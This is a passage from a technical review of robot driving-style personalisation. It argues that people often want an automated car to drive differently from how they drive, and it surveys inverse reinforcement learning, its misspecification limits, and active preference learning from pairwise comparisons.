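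A car that drives more defensively than its user may suit that user very well, but one that drives as defensively as possible probably will not. Schwager and colleagues show a recording from a real road in which a cruise control system slows for two successive drops in the speed limit, and the driver presses the accelerator four times to stop it slowing so early. The driver afterwards said they wanted the car to slow down later and more smoothly.

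Some people instead want the car to drive faster than they do. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, summarise a study by Hartwich and colleagues (2018) in which drivers aged 25 to 35 were more comfortable with their own style, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred one faster than theirs. Delmas and colleagues attribute the older drivers' slowness to age. If that is right, these drivers may have driven slowly because they had to, which would make them more like the joystick users than the students. Findings on age also conflict. Vasile and colleagues mention one study in which younger drivers rejected their own style and another in which older drivers preferred theirs to a more aggressive one.

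The next table shows how each study measured people's own driving.

| Study | People | Source of the own style | Wanted style compared with own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | 15 | Driving in a fixed simulator | More defensive overall |
| Haselberger and colleagues | 32 | Steering in a moving simulator | More passive |
| Saljoqi and colleagues | 28 | Driving in a simulator | Larger gap |
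| Shah and colleagues | 14 | Driving in a moving simulator | Slower, larger gap |
| Florida Atlantic University | 352 | Survey answers | Less aggressive, unless they trust the technology |
| Delmas and colleagues | 103 | Survey answers | About 3 km/h slower |
| Vasile and colleagues | 42 | Driving on a motorway | No significant difference |

All the recordings that show a gap come from simulators. Haselberger and colleagues point out that some people drive more aggressively in a simulator because nobody can get hurt. If so, a participant who asks for a calmer car might want it to drive the way they do on real roads. But passengers in a simulator can't get hurt either, so they should tolerate more aggressive driving too.

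Recent work in real vehicles does not resolve this. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues interviewed 27 passengers over 60 after a ride around Delft in a van that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. The interviews suggest that passengers need smooth, cautious driving that anticipates other traffic, but they cannot show whether this differs from how the passengers themselves drive, because nobody recorded that. A better test would record aggressive drivers on real roads and later let them adjust an automated car over many rides.

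### From driver to passenger

If people do want a different style from their own, the most direct explanation is that riding in a car differs from driving one, because the driver knows what is about to happen and can change it. Basu and colleagues cite Horswill and McKenna (1999), who found that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. Vasile and colleagues asked participants to rate their own driving from calm (1) to sporty (5), and then to guess how a passenger would rate it. The guesses were higher (2.90 compared with 2.62), so participants seemed to realise that the same driving feels sportier to a passenger.

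More support comes from *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022), which measured familiarity and comfort separately. In a moving simulator, 24 people experienced recorded drives by an aggressive and a defensive driver, and a third style produced by a machine-learning system. They rated how comfortable each ride was and, on a different day, how natural it was, meaning how close it was to their own driving. The 11 participants with the strongest taste for thrills found the aggressive and defensive styles about equally natural, but the defensive one more comfortable.

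Those 11 people saw some of their own driving in the aggressive style but did not want to ride that way. This is hard to reconcile with the students' ratings, which suggested that people simply want whatever style they believe is their own. However, the recordings were of other drivers, and comfort is only part of what people want from a car.

The same explanation fits trust. A passenger who doubts that the car can handle a situation has more reason to want extra room than one who trusts the car as much as themselves. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, 2022) also found that, in a simulated car that the driver has to supervise, trust helps predict which style people prefer and when they take over. Trust can change with experience. In the motorway study, average trust in automated systems rose from 3.47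 to 3.64 out of 5 after one ride. If growing trust makes people want a style closer to their own, a user's wishes might shift over months of use, and a car that learned them in the first week would become too timid. But the studies compare people who differ in trust, and do not show that raising one person's trust changes what they want.

The change of role involves more than style. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers preferred a highly automated system even though its lane changes were quite unlike theirs, apparently because they did not have to intervene. People may tolerate an unfamiliar style, or hardly notice it, when the car relieves them of work.

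### Mistaken self-knowledge, habit and risk

Both replay experiments show that people are poor at recognising their own driving, but they do have some idea of how they drive. On the motorway, participants who called themselves sporty tended to drive more aggressively (a correlation of 0.49). Someone can know that they drive faster than most people and still fail to pick their own lane change out of four.

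People who misjudge how they drive may still want a car to drive the way they actually do. A mismatch between how they drive and what they want arises if they want a car that drives like them but think they are calmer drivers than they are. In the experiment by Basu and colleagues, several students saw themselves as more defensive than they were on two of the tasks, but on the lane change with the slowing car, several saw themselves as slightly more aggressive than they were. There is firmer evidence that users will often be unable to report a mismatch, so a robot cannot rely on them to say that their demonstrations are misleading.

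Habit is a common explanation with little direct evidence. A driver may brake late out of habit rather than preference, and would then have no reason to want a car to do the same. Habit could also explain why the motorway drivers changed so little when asked for their desired style, but they would also have changed little if they liked the way they drove. To test the habit explanation, an experiment would have to change a driver's habits while keeping the role and the traffic the same, and none of these studies did so.

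People also deal with risk in ways that a simple reward model does not predict. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) describe a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, yet people tend to take the certain $100. The Boltzmann model cannot reproduce this if the reward is the average amount of money, because at every β it gives the certain $100 a probability of at most 50%. Kwon and colleagues instead used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. In their user studies, it predicted people's choices under risk more accurately.

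A robot that ignores such biases can infer the wrong reward from someone's behaviour, but the person may still want the robot to behave as they do. Somebody who takes the certain $100 might want their car to be just as careful, and might reject a car that gambled on their behalf even if it saved time on average. The example also does not explain why people in most of the driving studies drove less cautiously than they wanted the car to, since the bias it shows makes people too cautious. Prospect theory can also account for risky behaviour, for instance in a driver who is already late and hopes to avoid the loss. The results of Kwon and colleagues make biased risk-taking a plausible cause of mismatch, but no driving study here separates its effect from that of the change of role.

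### When the situation changes the preference

What people want also depends on the road, the weather and the traffic. In the study by Haselberger and colleagues, oncoming lorries made passengers significantly less relaxed with every style except the passive one, which moved over to give the lorries room. Rain made the sporty style less comfortable. Passengers were somewhat more relaxed with replays of their own driving in the rain than in dry weather, perhaps because they had steered more carefully in the rain, but this difference was not significant.

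Such changes are not necessarily mismatches. Delmas and colleagues found that on motorways, heavy rain lowered people's own speed from 128.5 to 107.2 km/h and the speed they wanted from the car from 125.2 to 103.5 km/h. The gap between the two barely changed, from 3.2 to 3.7 km/h. A robot that watched these people drive would learn that they want to go slower in the rain, and its estimate of the speed they want would be off by about as much as in clear weather.

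A gap that changes with the situation is worse for learning from demonstrations, because no fixed correction will work. Basu and colleagues found that the difference between the students' own driving style and their preferred one varied significantly from task to task (p = 0.0101). Some of that variation must come from differences in the options the students were given, since the "defensive" car was barely defensive on one task.

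Schwager and colleagues cite earlier work in which people consistently overruled their cruise control in a few specific bends on their commute but not in similar ones. A single set of weights on speed and distance could not reproduce that without features that distinguish those bends. Schwager and colleagues instead adjusted the speed at each location after the driver intervened, mixing the driver's correction with the car's original plan. In a simulator study with 43 people, this increased satisfaction and reduced interventions compared with the unadjusted system. The study did not include a car that copied manual driving, so it does not show how much of the gain came from avoiding a mismatch between how people drive and how they want the car to drive.

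### Robots other than cars

There is little evidence outside driving that people want a robot to act differently from how they act themselves. Basu's dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, argues that the same approach applies to other robots whose users want something different from what they demonstrate, but all her studies are of driving. Kwon and colleagues included a task in which people stacked cups with a robot arm, but it tested how well the robot could predict its partner under risk, not whether people wanted the arm to act as they would.

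The change of role is the cause most likely to apply to other robots, because they can also put a person in the position of a passenger. Someone who eats quickly may want a feeding robot to bring the spoon to their mouth slowly, especially before they trust it. There is less reason to expect the same reaction to an arm that sorts parcels on the far side of a room. Researchers could test this by repeating the disguised-driving experiment with a robot arm, replaying each person's own movements among several others and asking which they would want near them.

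## Why more demonstrations do not remove a mismatch

The longer a robot watches someone drive, the better it can estimate how that person drives. Random errors, such as an occasional misjudged gap, average out over many drives, but systematic errors do not. If the person wants the car to drive differently from how they drive, more demonstrations only make the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

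### Ten drives

In the merging example, the user drives by the weights (0.8, 0.6) and wants the car to use (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the robot starts with an even belief between the two. At β = 10, a brisk merge is about five times as likely under the driving weights, so it multiplies the odds in their favour by five, and a gentle merge divides the odds by the same amount. In natural logarithms, each brisk merge adds 1.6 and each gentle one subtracts 1.6. The user merges briskly 83.2% of the time, so on average each drive adds

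0.832 × 1.6 − 0.168 × 1.6 ≈ 1.06

Ten drives add about 10.6, which corresponds to odds of roughly 41,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong weights.

The user's gentle merges are random departures from the driving weights. A single drive has a 17% chance of containing one and giving a false picture of how the user drives. More drives make the picture more accurate, which helps a user who wants the car to copy them. But for the user in the example, the gentle merges were the only evidence for the right weights, and averaging over more drives removes that evidence. The chance that the robot favours the right weights falls from 17% after one drive to about 0.3% after ten, because gentle merges rarely outnumber brisk ones over that many drives.

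Lowering β only delays the wrong conclusion. If the robot assumes β = 2 and the user drives exactly as before, each merge moves the log odds by 0.32. The odds for the wrong weights are then about 8 to 1 after ten drives and back to 41,000 to 1 after fifty. Setting β to zero would keep the robot from learning the wrong weights only because it would learn nothing from the drives.

The robot could instead consider a third possibility, that the user drives by (0.8, 0.6) but wants the car to use (0.6, 0.8). This predicts brisk merges 83% of the time, as does the possibility that the user wants the car to drive as they do. If the robot starts by giving the two equal probability, they will therefore still be equally probable after a thousand drives. That is better than false certainty, but the robot cannot tell which merge to make.

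### Three premises

The argument for learning what a person wants from demonstrations has three premises:

1. The person acts on a stable reward.
2. When their actions fall short of that reward, the errors are random.
3. That reward is the one they want the robot to use.

If all three premises hold, demonstrations in varied enough scenes bring the robot steadily closer to what the person wants. Which premises fail depends on the cause of the mismatch.

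| Cause | Premise that fails | Merging example |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances that no feature records | The reward is stable | The user merges briskly on days when they are late for work |
| Limited controls or lack of skill | Errors are random | The user tries to merge gently and always ends up merging briskly |
| Habit, or a bias about risk | Errors are random | The user merges briskly out of habit, although they would rather not |
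| Change of role | The person wants the robot to use the same reward | The user enjoys a brisk merge at the wheel but not as a passenger |
| Mistaken self-knowledge | The person wants the robot to use the same reward | The user wants a car that drives like them, but thinks they merge gently |

Better equipment or a better model of human error might help when a user's errors are not random. Neither helps when the user goes from driver to passenger, because that user makes no systematic error. They drive as they intend to but want the car to drive differently, as did many of the students Basu and colleagues tested.

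A method can use comparisons and still assume that people want the robot to follow the same reward they act on themselves. The STAGE method of Liu and colleagues, for example, uses preferences to place the user's own driving style on a continuous scale, and the car then adopts that style.

### Separating goals from biases

The robot that could not decide between its two explanations of the brisk merges faces a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner therefore contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can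 ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

At least four accounts therefore fit a user who merges briskly:

- They care most about progress and drive accordingly.
- They care most about the gap, but habit makes them merge briskly.
- They want nothing in particular and would merge briskly in any case.
- They dislike both progress and large gaps, and always do what they like least.

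Choosing the simplest account of a person's behaviour does not settle what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Reversing both barely lengthens the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible person from someone who wants the opposite and always gets it wrong. An account in which the person wants nothing is about as short as any, since it only has to describe the behaviour and add a reward of zero. They also argue, without proving it, that the account most people would accept is longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

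These results assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would add nothing. They also allow the planner to be any function, and the result about simplicity assumes a programming language that was not contrived to make one account short. Ruling out bizarre planners would reduce the ambiguity, but the observer cannot learn from behaviour which planners are bizarre. Armstrong and Mindermann call rules for excluding planners normative assumptions, and suggest that people can read each other's wishes because they share many of these assumptions.

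In one example, a poker player, Alice, holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Watching her play other hands would help only an observer who already assumes a good deal about how people pursue money or affection.

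An answer to a comparison is also behaviour, so the same result applies to it. In principle, a passenger could want the brisk merge and always choose the gentle one. But comparisons rely on a more believable assumption, which is that people asked which ride they want will usually pick that ride. Learning from demonstrations requires assuming that people drive the way they want a car to drive them.

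### A wrong model of the person

Most IRL methods avoid this ambiguity by fixing the planner in advance, usually as the Boltzmann model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how wrong the fixed model can be before it misleads the robot. The paper assumes a finite number of states and actions and unlimited data on the person's behaviour. Under these assumptions, a robot that uses the Boltzmann model still ranks all policies correctly if only its β is wrong, but any other error in the model can make it rank some incorrectly. This agrees with the ten drives, where the wrong β slowed the robot's learning without changing its direction.

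If the robot only needs to find the best policy, the person's errors can take almost any form, provided they sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often. A robot that assumes the person never errs cannot tolerate such errors. The user in the merging example fails even this looser condition, because they make the gentle merge only 17% of the time, though it is best by the weights they want the car to use.

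Classifying a reward as simply right or wrong is crude, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards at distance 0 rank all policies the same way. If the brisk and gentle merges are the only options, the driving and passenger weights are at the maximum distance of 1, because they rank the two merges in opposite orders. Comparing the numbers in the weights would not show this.

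One of their theorems covers a person who follows the Boltzmann model but acts on a shifted version of the reward they want the robot to learn. If the robot learns through IRL, its error is exactly as large as the shift.

Other errors can grow, because very different rewards can produce nearly identical behaviour. A driver with weights (0.71, 0.70) merges briskly 52% of the time, and one with weights (0.70, 0.71) does so 48% of the time. A bias that moved either driver's behaviour by a few percentage points would therefore make the robot rank the merges in the wrong order. These two drivers would hardly mind, since each barely prefers one merge to the other. But the mistake would matter to someone who has a strong preference and drives so erratically that they also merge briskly about half the time.

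A nearly correct discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts, does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking. Skalse and Abate expected in 2022 that it would, but by 2024 they had proved otherwise. However small the error in the discount rate, or in the robot's model of where actions lead, the inferred reward can be a distance of about 0.5 from the true one. These are worst cases over a very wide range of rewards. A robot that considers only weighted sums of a few features might avoid some of them, as long as the true reward is among its candidates. It would still have the mismatch, because a weighted sum of two features can express both the driving weights and the passenger weights.

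### Learning the bias from data

A robot could also try to learn a person's planner instead of assuming one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people who moved around small grids to reach rewards. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to the temptation of a nearby reward, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network learned how they turned rewards into movements, and the researchers then used it in reverse to infer rewards from behaviour. The table shows how much reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum and averaged over all kinds of simulated people.

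| Method | Extra information or assumption | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal person | The person never errs | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann person | All errors are random | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner first, then the rewards | The true rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn both together, starting from an optimal planner | The person is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn both together from an arbitrary start | Neither of these | 2.6% |

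The methods that learn a planner also assume that a person plans the same way in every task. The last row shows that this assumption alone helps little, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

The neural network also planned imprecisely. When the simulated person acted optimally, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the network trained on known rewards scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases. This conclusion seems too pessimistic for noisy demonstrators, since the exact planner scored only 8.7% when the person's errors were purely random, and 71.9% on average. A more accurate network would also reduce the loss.

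For a car, the extra information is harder to get than a better network. With known rewards, a robot could learn that people who want (0.6, 0.8) tend to drive by (0.8, 0.6), but someone would first have to find out what those people want from a car in many scenes. Assuming that the user is close to optimal does not help, because the user in the example is nearly optimal by the driving weights, so the robot would learn exactly those weights.

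If the robot already knows the person's bias, the bias can even help it learn what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice does not reveal which one they value more. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### Ranking poor demonstrations

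Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used a different kind of extra information, a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Ordinary IRL searches for a reward under which the demonstrations score highly, so the robot rarely does much better than its teacher. Their method, T-REX, searches for a reward that explains the ranking. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to train a neural network on short clips from pairs of demonstrations, so that the clip from the better demonstration gets the higher total reward. If the better demonstrations are consistently faster, for instance, the learned reward can favour speeds that no demonstration reached.

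The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, using 12 ranked demonstrations for most of them, all produced by partly trained programs. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout it scored 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, but in Hero it scored 0, compared with 13,235. When novice players supplied the demonstrations and the researchers ranked them by true score, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games.

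The ranking does not have to be perfect. In another test, online workers watched pairs of videos and chose the better performance. They ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. The researchers also ranked a learning program's attempts from earliest to latest, assuming that later ones were better. This usually worked about as well as using the true ranking in tests on simulated walking robots.

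Later work still needed a ranking. *SLOT-V* (2022) adapted T-REX to robot arm motions that make the robot's goal easy for an observer to guess, and ranked the motions by a score for how clear each one was. Bıyık and colleagues cite two further papers from 2020 on learning from poor demonstrations. They present this work as one of two ways forward, and the other is to go beyond demonstrations.

Unlike a game, a merge has no score to determine which attempt is better. If the user in the example ranked their own drives by how well they thought they had driven, the brisk merges would come first, and T-REX might extrapolate to even brisker ones. The user would have to rank the drives as a passenger for the gentler merges to come first, and the robot could then learn to merge more gently than the user ever had. But anyone who weights the gap even slightly more than progress would give the same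 ranking in this scene, so it shows the direction of the correction but very little about its size. Such a ranking is also a set of comparisons, limited to motions the user was able to produce.

### From how someone drives to how they want to be driven

A more direct approach is to learn a person's own style and then correct it. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people each drive a simulator for ten minutes on a two-lane road with light traffic. Their system summarised each driver's style in three numbers, which determined the car's speed, following distance and timing of lane changes. The drivers also filled in a questionnaire about aggressive driving, scored from 11 to 55. The system used their answers to learn which direction to move the three numbers to make a style more or less aggressive while leaving other habits, such as the time spent in the left lane, largely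 unchanged.

Another 24 people drove the simulator and rode in several versions of their own driving style. One copied it, one was 15 points more aggressive on the questionnaire's scale, and one was 15 points more cautious. More than 20% of the participants preferred the aggressive version, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. Making every car more cautious than its owner would therefore take it further from what about one person in five prefers.

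It is hard to predict which correction a person wants. Conscientious people tended to rate the cautious version higher than the copy, and people who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version higher. Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and with so many possible correlations among 24 people, some of these may be due to chance. Everyone also received the same 15-point shift, and the researchers leave the question of how large it should be for each person to future work. Trust might help, but it was only a weak guide in the survey by Delmas and colleagues.

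An average correction can also create a mismatch where there was none. In the merging example, adding (−0.2, +0.2) to the driving weights gives the right result for the user who wants gentle merges. Another user who drives by the same weights may be happy with brisk merges, but the corrected car would merge gently. To tell the two users apart, the robot needs evidence of what each wants from the car, such as ratings, adjustments or comparisons of rides.

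The robot can still use driving data as a starting point. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) builds a model of human driving from 22 laps of a test track by skilled drivers who were told to drive either comfortably or quickly. The method uses four of the five recorded styles to generate 243 artificial comparisons, which the robot learns from before it asks the user anything. In the simulated test, the user's preferences came from the fifth style, so the test assumed that people want a car to drive the way some person drives and does not show what happens when the starting point is wrong. In the merging example, a robot that had watched ten drives and trusted them as much as the passenger's answers would need, on average, ten answers to get back to even odds.

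## Learning a reward from comparisons

A person comparing two motions can judge them as a passenger would, without having to produce either one. But a choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information, and a choice between two random trajectories often conveys far less. Much of the research on comparisons is therefore about which questions to ask.

### Asking one question at a time

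Sadigh and colleagues developed an algorithm that many later methods modify. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it repeats four steps:

1. The robot holds a belief over the weights. At first, every weight vector of length at most 1 is equally likely.
2. The robot computes two feasible trajectories that should make an informative question under this belief.
3. The user watches both and picks one.
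4. The robot multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the probability that someone with those weights would have made this choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Bıyık and Sadigh represent the belief by 1,000 sample weight vectors, since it has no simple formula, and use their average as the robot's estimate. To draw the samples faster, they simplify the choice rule. The user's answer reduces a weight vector's probability only if that vector gives the rejected option a higher reward, and the reduction grows with the difference in reward. In the merging example, when the passenger picks the gentle merge, the probability of the passenger weights is unchanged and that of the driving weights is multiplied by exp(−1.6), or 20%. After rescaling, the belief in the passenger weights is 83%, the same as under the full choice rule.

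### Why both options must be feasible

The answer to a question depends only on how the two trajectories differ in their features:

ψ = Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)

ψ is (−0.8, 0.8) for the gentle merge against the brisk one. The most useful ψ may not match the difference between any two real motions, so searching for it directly, though simpler, may not work. If ψ were twice as large, the passenger would pick the merge they want 96% of the time instead of 83%. But the car would need a merge much faster than the brisk one, or one that left a much larger gap than the gentle one, and its engine or the traffic may allow neither.

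An animation could still show an impossible merge, such as a car sliding straight sideways into the next lane. But the user might dislike it because it looks wrong. No feature measures that, so the robot would wrongly infer a preference about progress or gaps.

Sadigh and colleagues therefore search over controls instead of features. Each question has one starting state, one set of actions for the other cars and two sequences of controls for the robot's own car, so the user compares two ways of driving in the same situation. The dynamics f turn each sequence into a trajectory, which ensures that both options obey the physics. An optimisation method then uses the slope of the question's score to adjust the controls until the score stops rising.

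In simulated driving, this method approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not compute new trajectories for them. However, its search may find only the best question near its starting point, not the best one overall.

### Volume removal and its flaw

To choose a question, the robot needs a score for it. Suppose p̄ is the probability that the user picks the first option, averaged over the robot's belief. If the user does pick it, the multiplication in step 4 leaves a total of p̄ before rescaling, so it removes 1 − p̄. If they pick the second option, it removes p̄. Sadigh and colleagues call the amount removed "volume" and choose the question that maximises the smaller of the two amounts:

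maximise min(p̄, 1 − p̄)

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, analyse a closely related score, the volume that the robot expects to remove:

p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

Both scores are highest when p̄ = 0.5, which is when the robot is least able to predict the user's answer. But the robot may be unable to predict the answer because the user has no reason to prefer either option.

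The extreme case is a pair of identical trajectories. Whatever the weights, the choice rule gives each option a probability of exactly 0.5. So p̄ = 0.5 and the expected volume removed, 2p̄(1 − p̄), is 0.5, which is the maximum for any question with two options. Volume removal therefore gives this question the best possible score, although the answer reveals nothing, because it halves the probability of every weight vector and rescaling restores the original values.

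Volume removal has nevertheless worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the imperfect search, which often stops at a useful question before it finds a useless one. The proof also depends on the exact choice rule. If a robot scored its questions with the simplified rule that Bıyık and Sadigh use for sampling, the identical pair would remove no volume and the comparison of brisk with gentle would remove 0.40.

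### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume with information gain, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for an answer with probabilities p and 1 − p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The information gain of a question equals

H(answer) − average over the belief of H(answer given the weights)

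The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the user will say. The second measures how unsure the user would be, given what they want. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the user can give with confidence.

Suppose again that the driving and passenger weights are equally likely. The robot cannot predict whether the user will pick the brisk merge or the gentle one, so the first term is 1 bit. A user with either set of weights picks their favourite 83% of the time, so the second term is 0.65 bits and the information gain is 0.35 bits. The table compares this question with three others.

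| Question | Volume removed | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | User's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk against gentle | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| A merge against an identical one | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.62, 0.58) against (0.58, 0.62) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Brisk against (0.1, 0.1) | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Under 0.001 |

Volume removal cannot distinguish the first three questions. The third is more likely to cause trouble, since an optimiser may well find two merges whose difference is too small for anyone to see. In the last question, one merge is slower and also leaves a smaller gap. This question is very easy to answer, but everyone would give the same answer, so both scores are almost zero.

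Information gain takes no more computation than volume removal, and by 2025 it had become the usual choice. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes it as the standard for preference learning and pairs it with the older methods in its experiments.

### Do people find these questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues tested both scores with people on three tasks. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and 12 answered questions about Fetch, a real robot with an arm. For each task, a participant answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain. The two kinds came in random order, and participants did not know which method had chosen each question.

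After each question, participants rated how easy the choice was and said whether they could tell the options apart. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that participants could not tell apart, and the methods differed significantly on this measure for the car and the tossing robot.

At the end, participants saw two trajectories for each simulated task, one optimised for the weights learned by each method. They preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). This result matters more for personalisation than the effort of answering, because it concerns the robot's behaviour. Bıyık and colleagues left Fetch out of this test because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long. They had also asked participants to rank the features beforehand to help them answer consistently, so ordinary users might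 be less consistent.

In simulations with 100 randomly chosen rewards, information gain also learned faster than volume removal on all four tasks. The researchers measured success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This measure can overstate success, since the driving weights and the passenger weights have an alignment of 0.96 but rank the brisk and gentle merges in opposite orders.

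Another way to make questions easier is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive:

P(ξ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(ξ₂) − R(ξ₁)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) P(ξ₁) P(ξ₂)

Setting δ to zero gives the ordinary choice rule. When the passenger compares the brisk and gentle merges at β = 10, the scaled rewards differ by 1.6, and raising δ from 0 to 1 reduces how often they pick the brisk one by mistake from 17% to 7%. In the simulations, the extra answer reduced mistakes. It also meant that a pair of identical trajectories was no longer the best question under volume removal, though learning was still faster with information gain.

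### When to stop asking

Questions become less useful as the robot learns. In the merging example, the first comparison of brisk and gentle provides 0.35 bits of information. If the passenger picks the gentle merge, asking again provides 0.20 bits, and if they pick it a second time, asking a third time provides only 0.06.

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, based on, for example, how long the question takes to answer. The robot stops asking when the result is negative for every question. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot in the example would stop after two gentle answers, when it is 96% sure of the passenger weights. If the first two answers disagreed, its belief would return to 50% and it would keep asking.

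This rule is provably optimal by the paper's measure. Answers partly repeat each other, so several together cannot be worth more than the sum of what each would be worth if the robot asked its question now. So if the best single question is not worth asking, no series of questions is either.

It is hard to decide how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues tuned the penalty for asking a question on 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others, for whom the robot stopped asking at close to the best moment. The penalty was smaller for questions in which one feature differed much more than the rest, because such questions may be easier to interpret. A carmaker would have to set the penalty for real passengers, some of whom would be much more patient than others.

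Also, learning more about the weights does not always improve the robot's behaviour. Once the robot knows that the user weights the gap more than progress, learning how much more may not change how the car merges. *APReL* (2021), a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, includes a method that chooses questions by regret instead. Regret is the reward a user would lose if the robot acted on the wrong weights, so this method focuses on mistakes that matter to the user.

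### What the user sees

Choosing questions by information gain mainly makes the early ones easy to answer. When the robot knows little, it can find two options that are equally good on average across the users it considers possible, even though each of those users would clearly prefer one. As its belief narrows, options that tie under its estimate are also nearly tied for the actual user, so the questions get harder.

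*Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out another consequence, that the user may not notice any progress. A robot that is almost certain of the passenger's weights might show one merge scoring (0.8, 0.2) and another scoring (0.2, 0.65). Both earn 0.64, so the question may help refine the weights, but the gentle merge would earn 0.92. The user sees two mediocre merges and may conclude that the earlier answers had no effect. The paper's method therefore looks for questions whose options also get visibly better over time.

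The standard choice rule may also be wrong about which questions are easy, since it treats people as more reliable the further apart two rewards are. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) models the reliability of an answer separately and looks for options that are distinct enough to tell apart but similar enough to compare. Among other uses, it applies this method to tuning a simulated mobile robot's controller gains, which set how strongly the robot corrects its course. Engineers normally adjust these gains by hand, but with this method a person chooses between the resulting motions instead.

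Users may also not understand why the robot is asking. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a study in which participants answered ten questions on each of two coffee-carrying tasks, some of them with an explanation. The robot had already learned from a few example trajectories and asked about what they had left unclear, such as how far to stay from a laptop. An explanation could help a user attend to the right part of the motion, but it could also make the laptop seem more important than the user had thought.

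### Batches of questions

Computing each question separately is slow. In tests by Bıyık and Sadigh, the method of Sadigh and colleagues averaged 79 seconds per question for simulated driving and 189 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. At 79 seconds each, a person answering 150 questions would wait more than three hours. Bıyık and colleagues note that participants in Palan and colleagues' study raised concerns about the speed of this kind of system.

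Bıyık and Sadigh instead compute ten questions at a time and update the belief only after the user has answered all ten. Taking the ten highest-scoring questions works badly because they are nearly identical. If brisk against gentle scores highest, nine slight variations on it will score almost as high, and their answers will add little.

Their best method, successive elimination, starts with 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, each a possible question, and keeps the 200 with the highest scores. It then discards the lower-scoring of the two most similar questions, and repeats this until ten remain. The average time per question fell to about four seconds on most tasks and five and a half for driving. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours the batch methods, because these choose from a ready-made pool while the slower method searches for new controls each time.

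Within a batch, the robot cannot use the first answer to choose the second question, so it usually needs more questions in total. On a simple test system, the robot learned the most from each answer when it asked one question at a time. But on two other tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing an object, the one-at-a-time method did worse, probably because its search got stuck.

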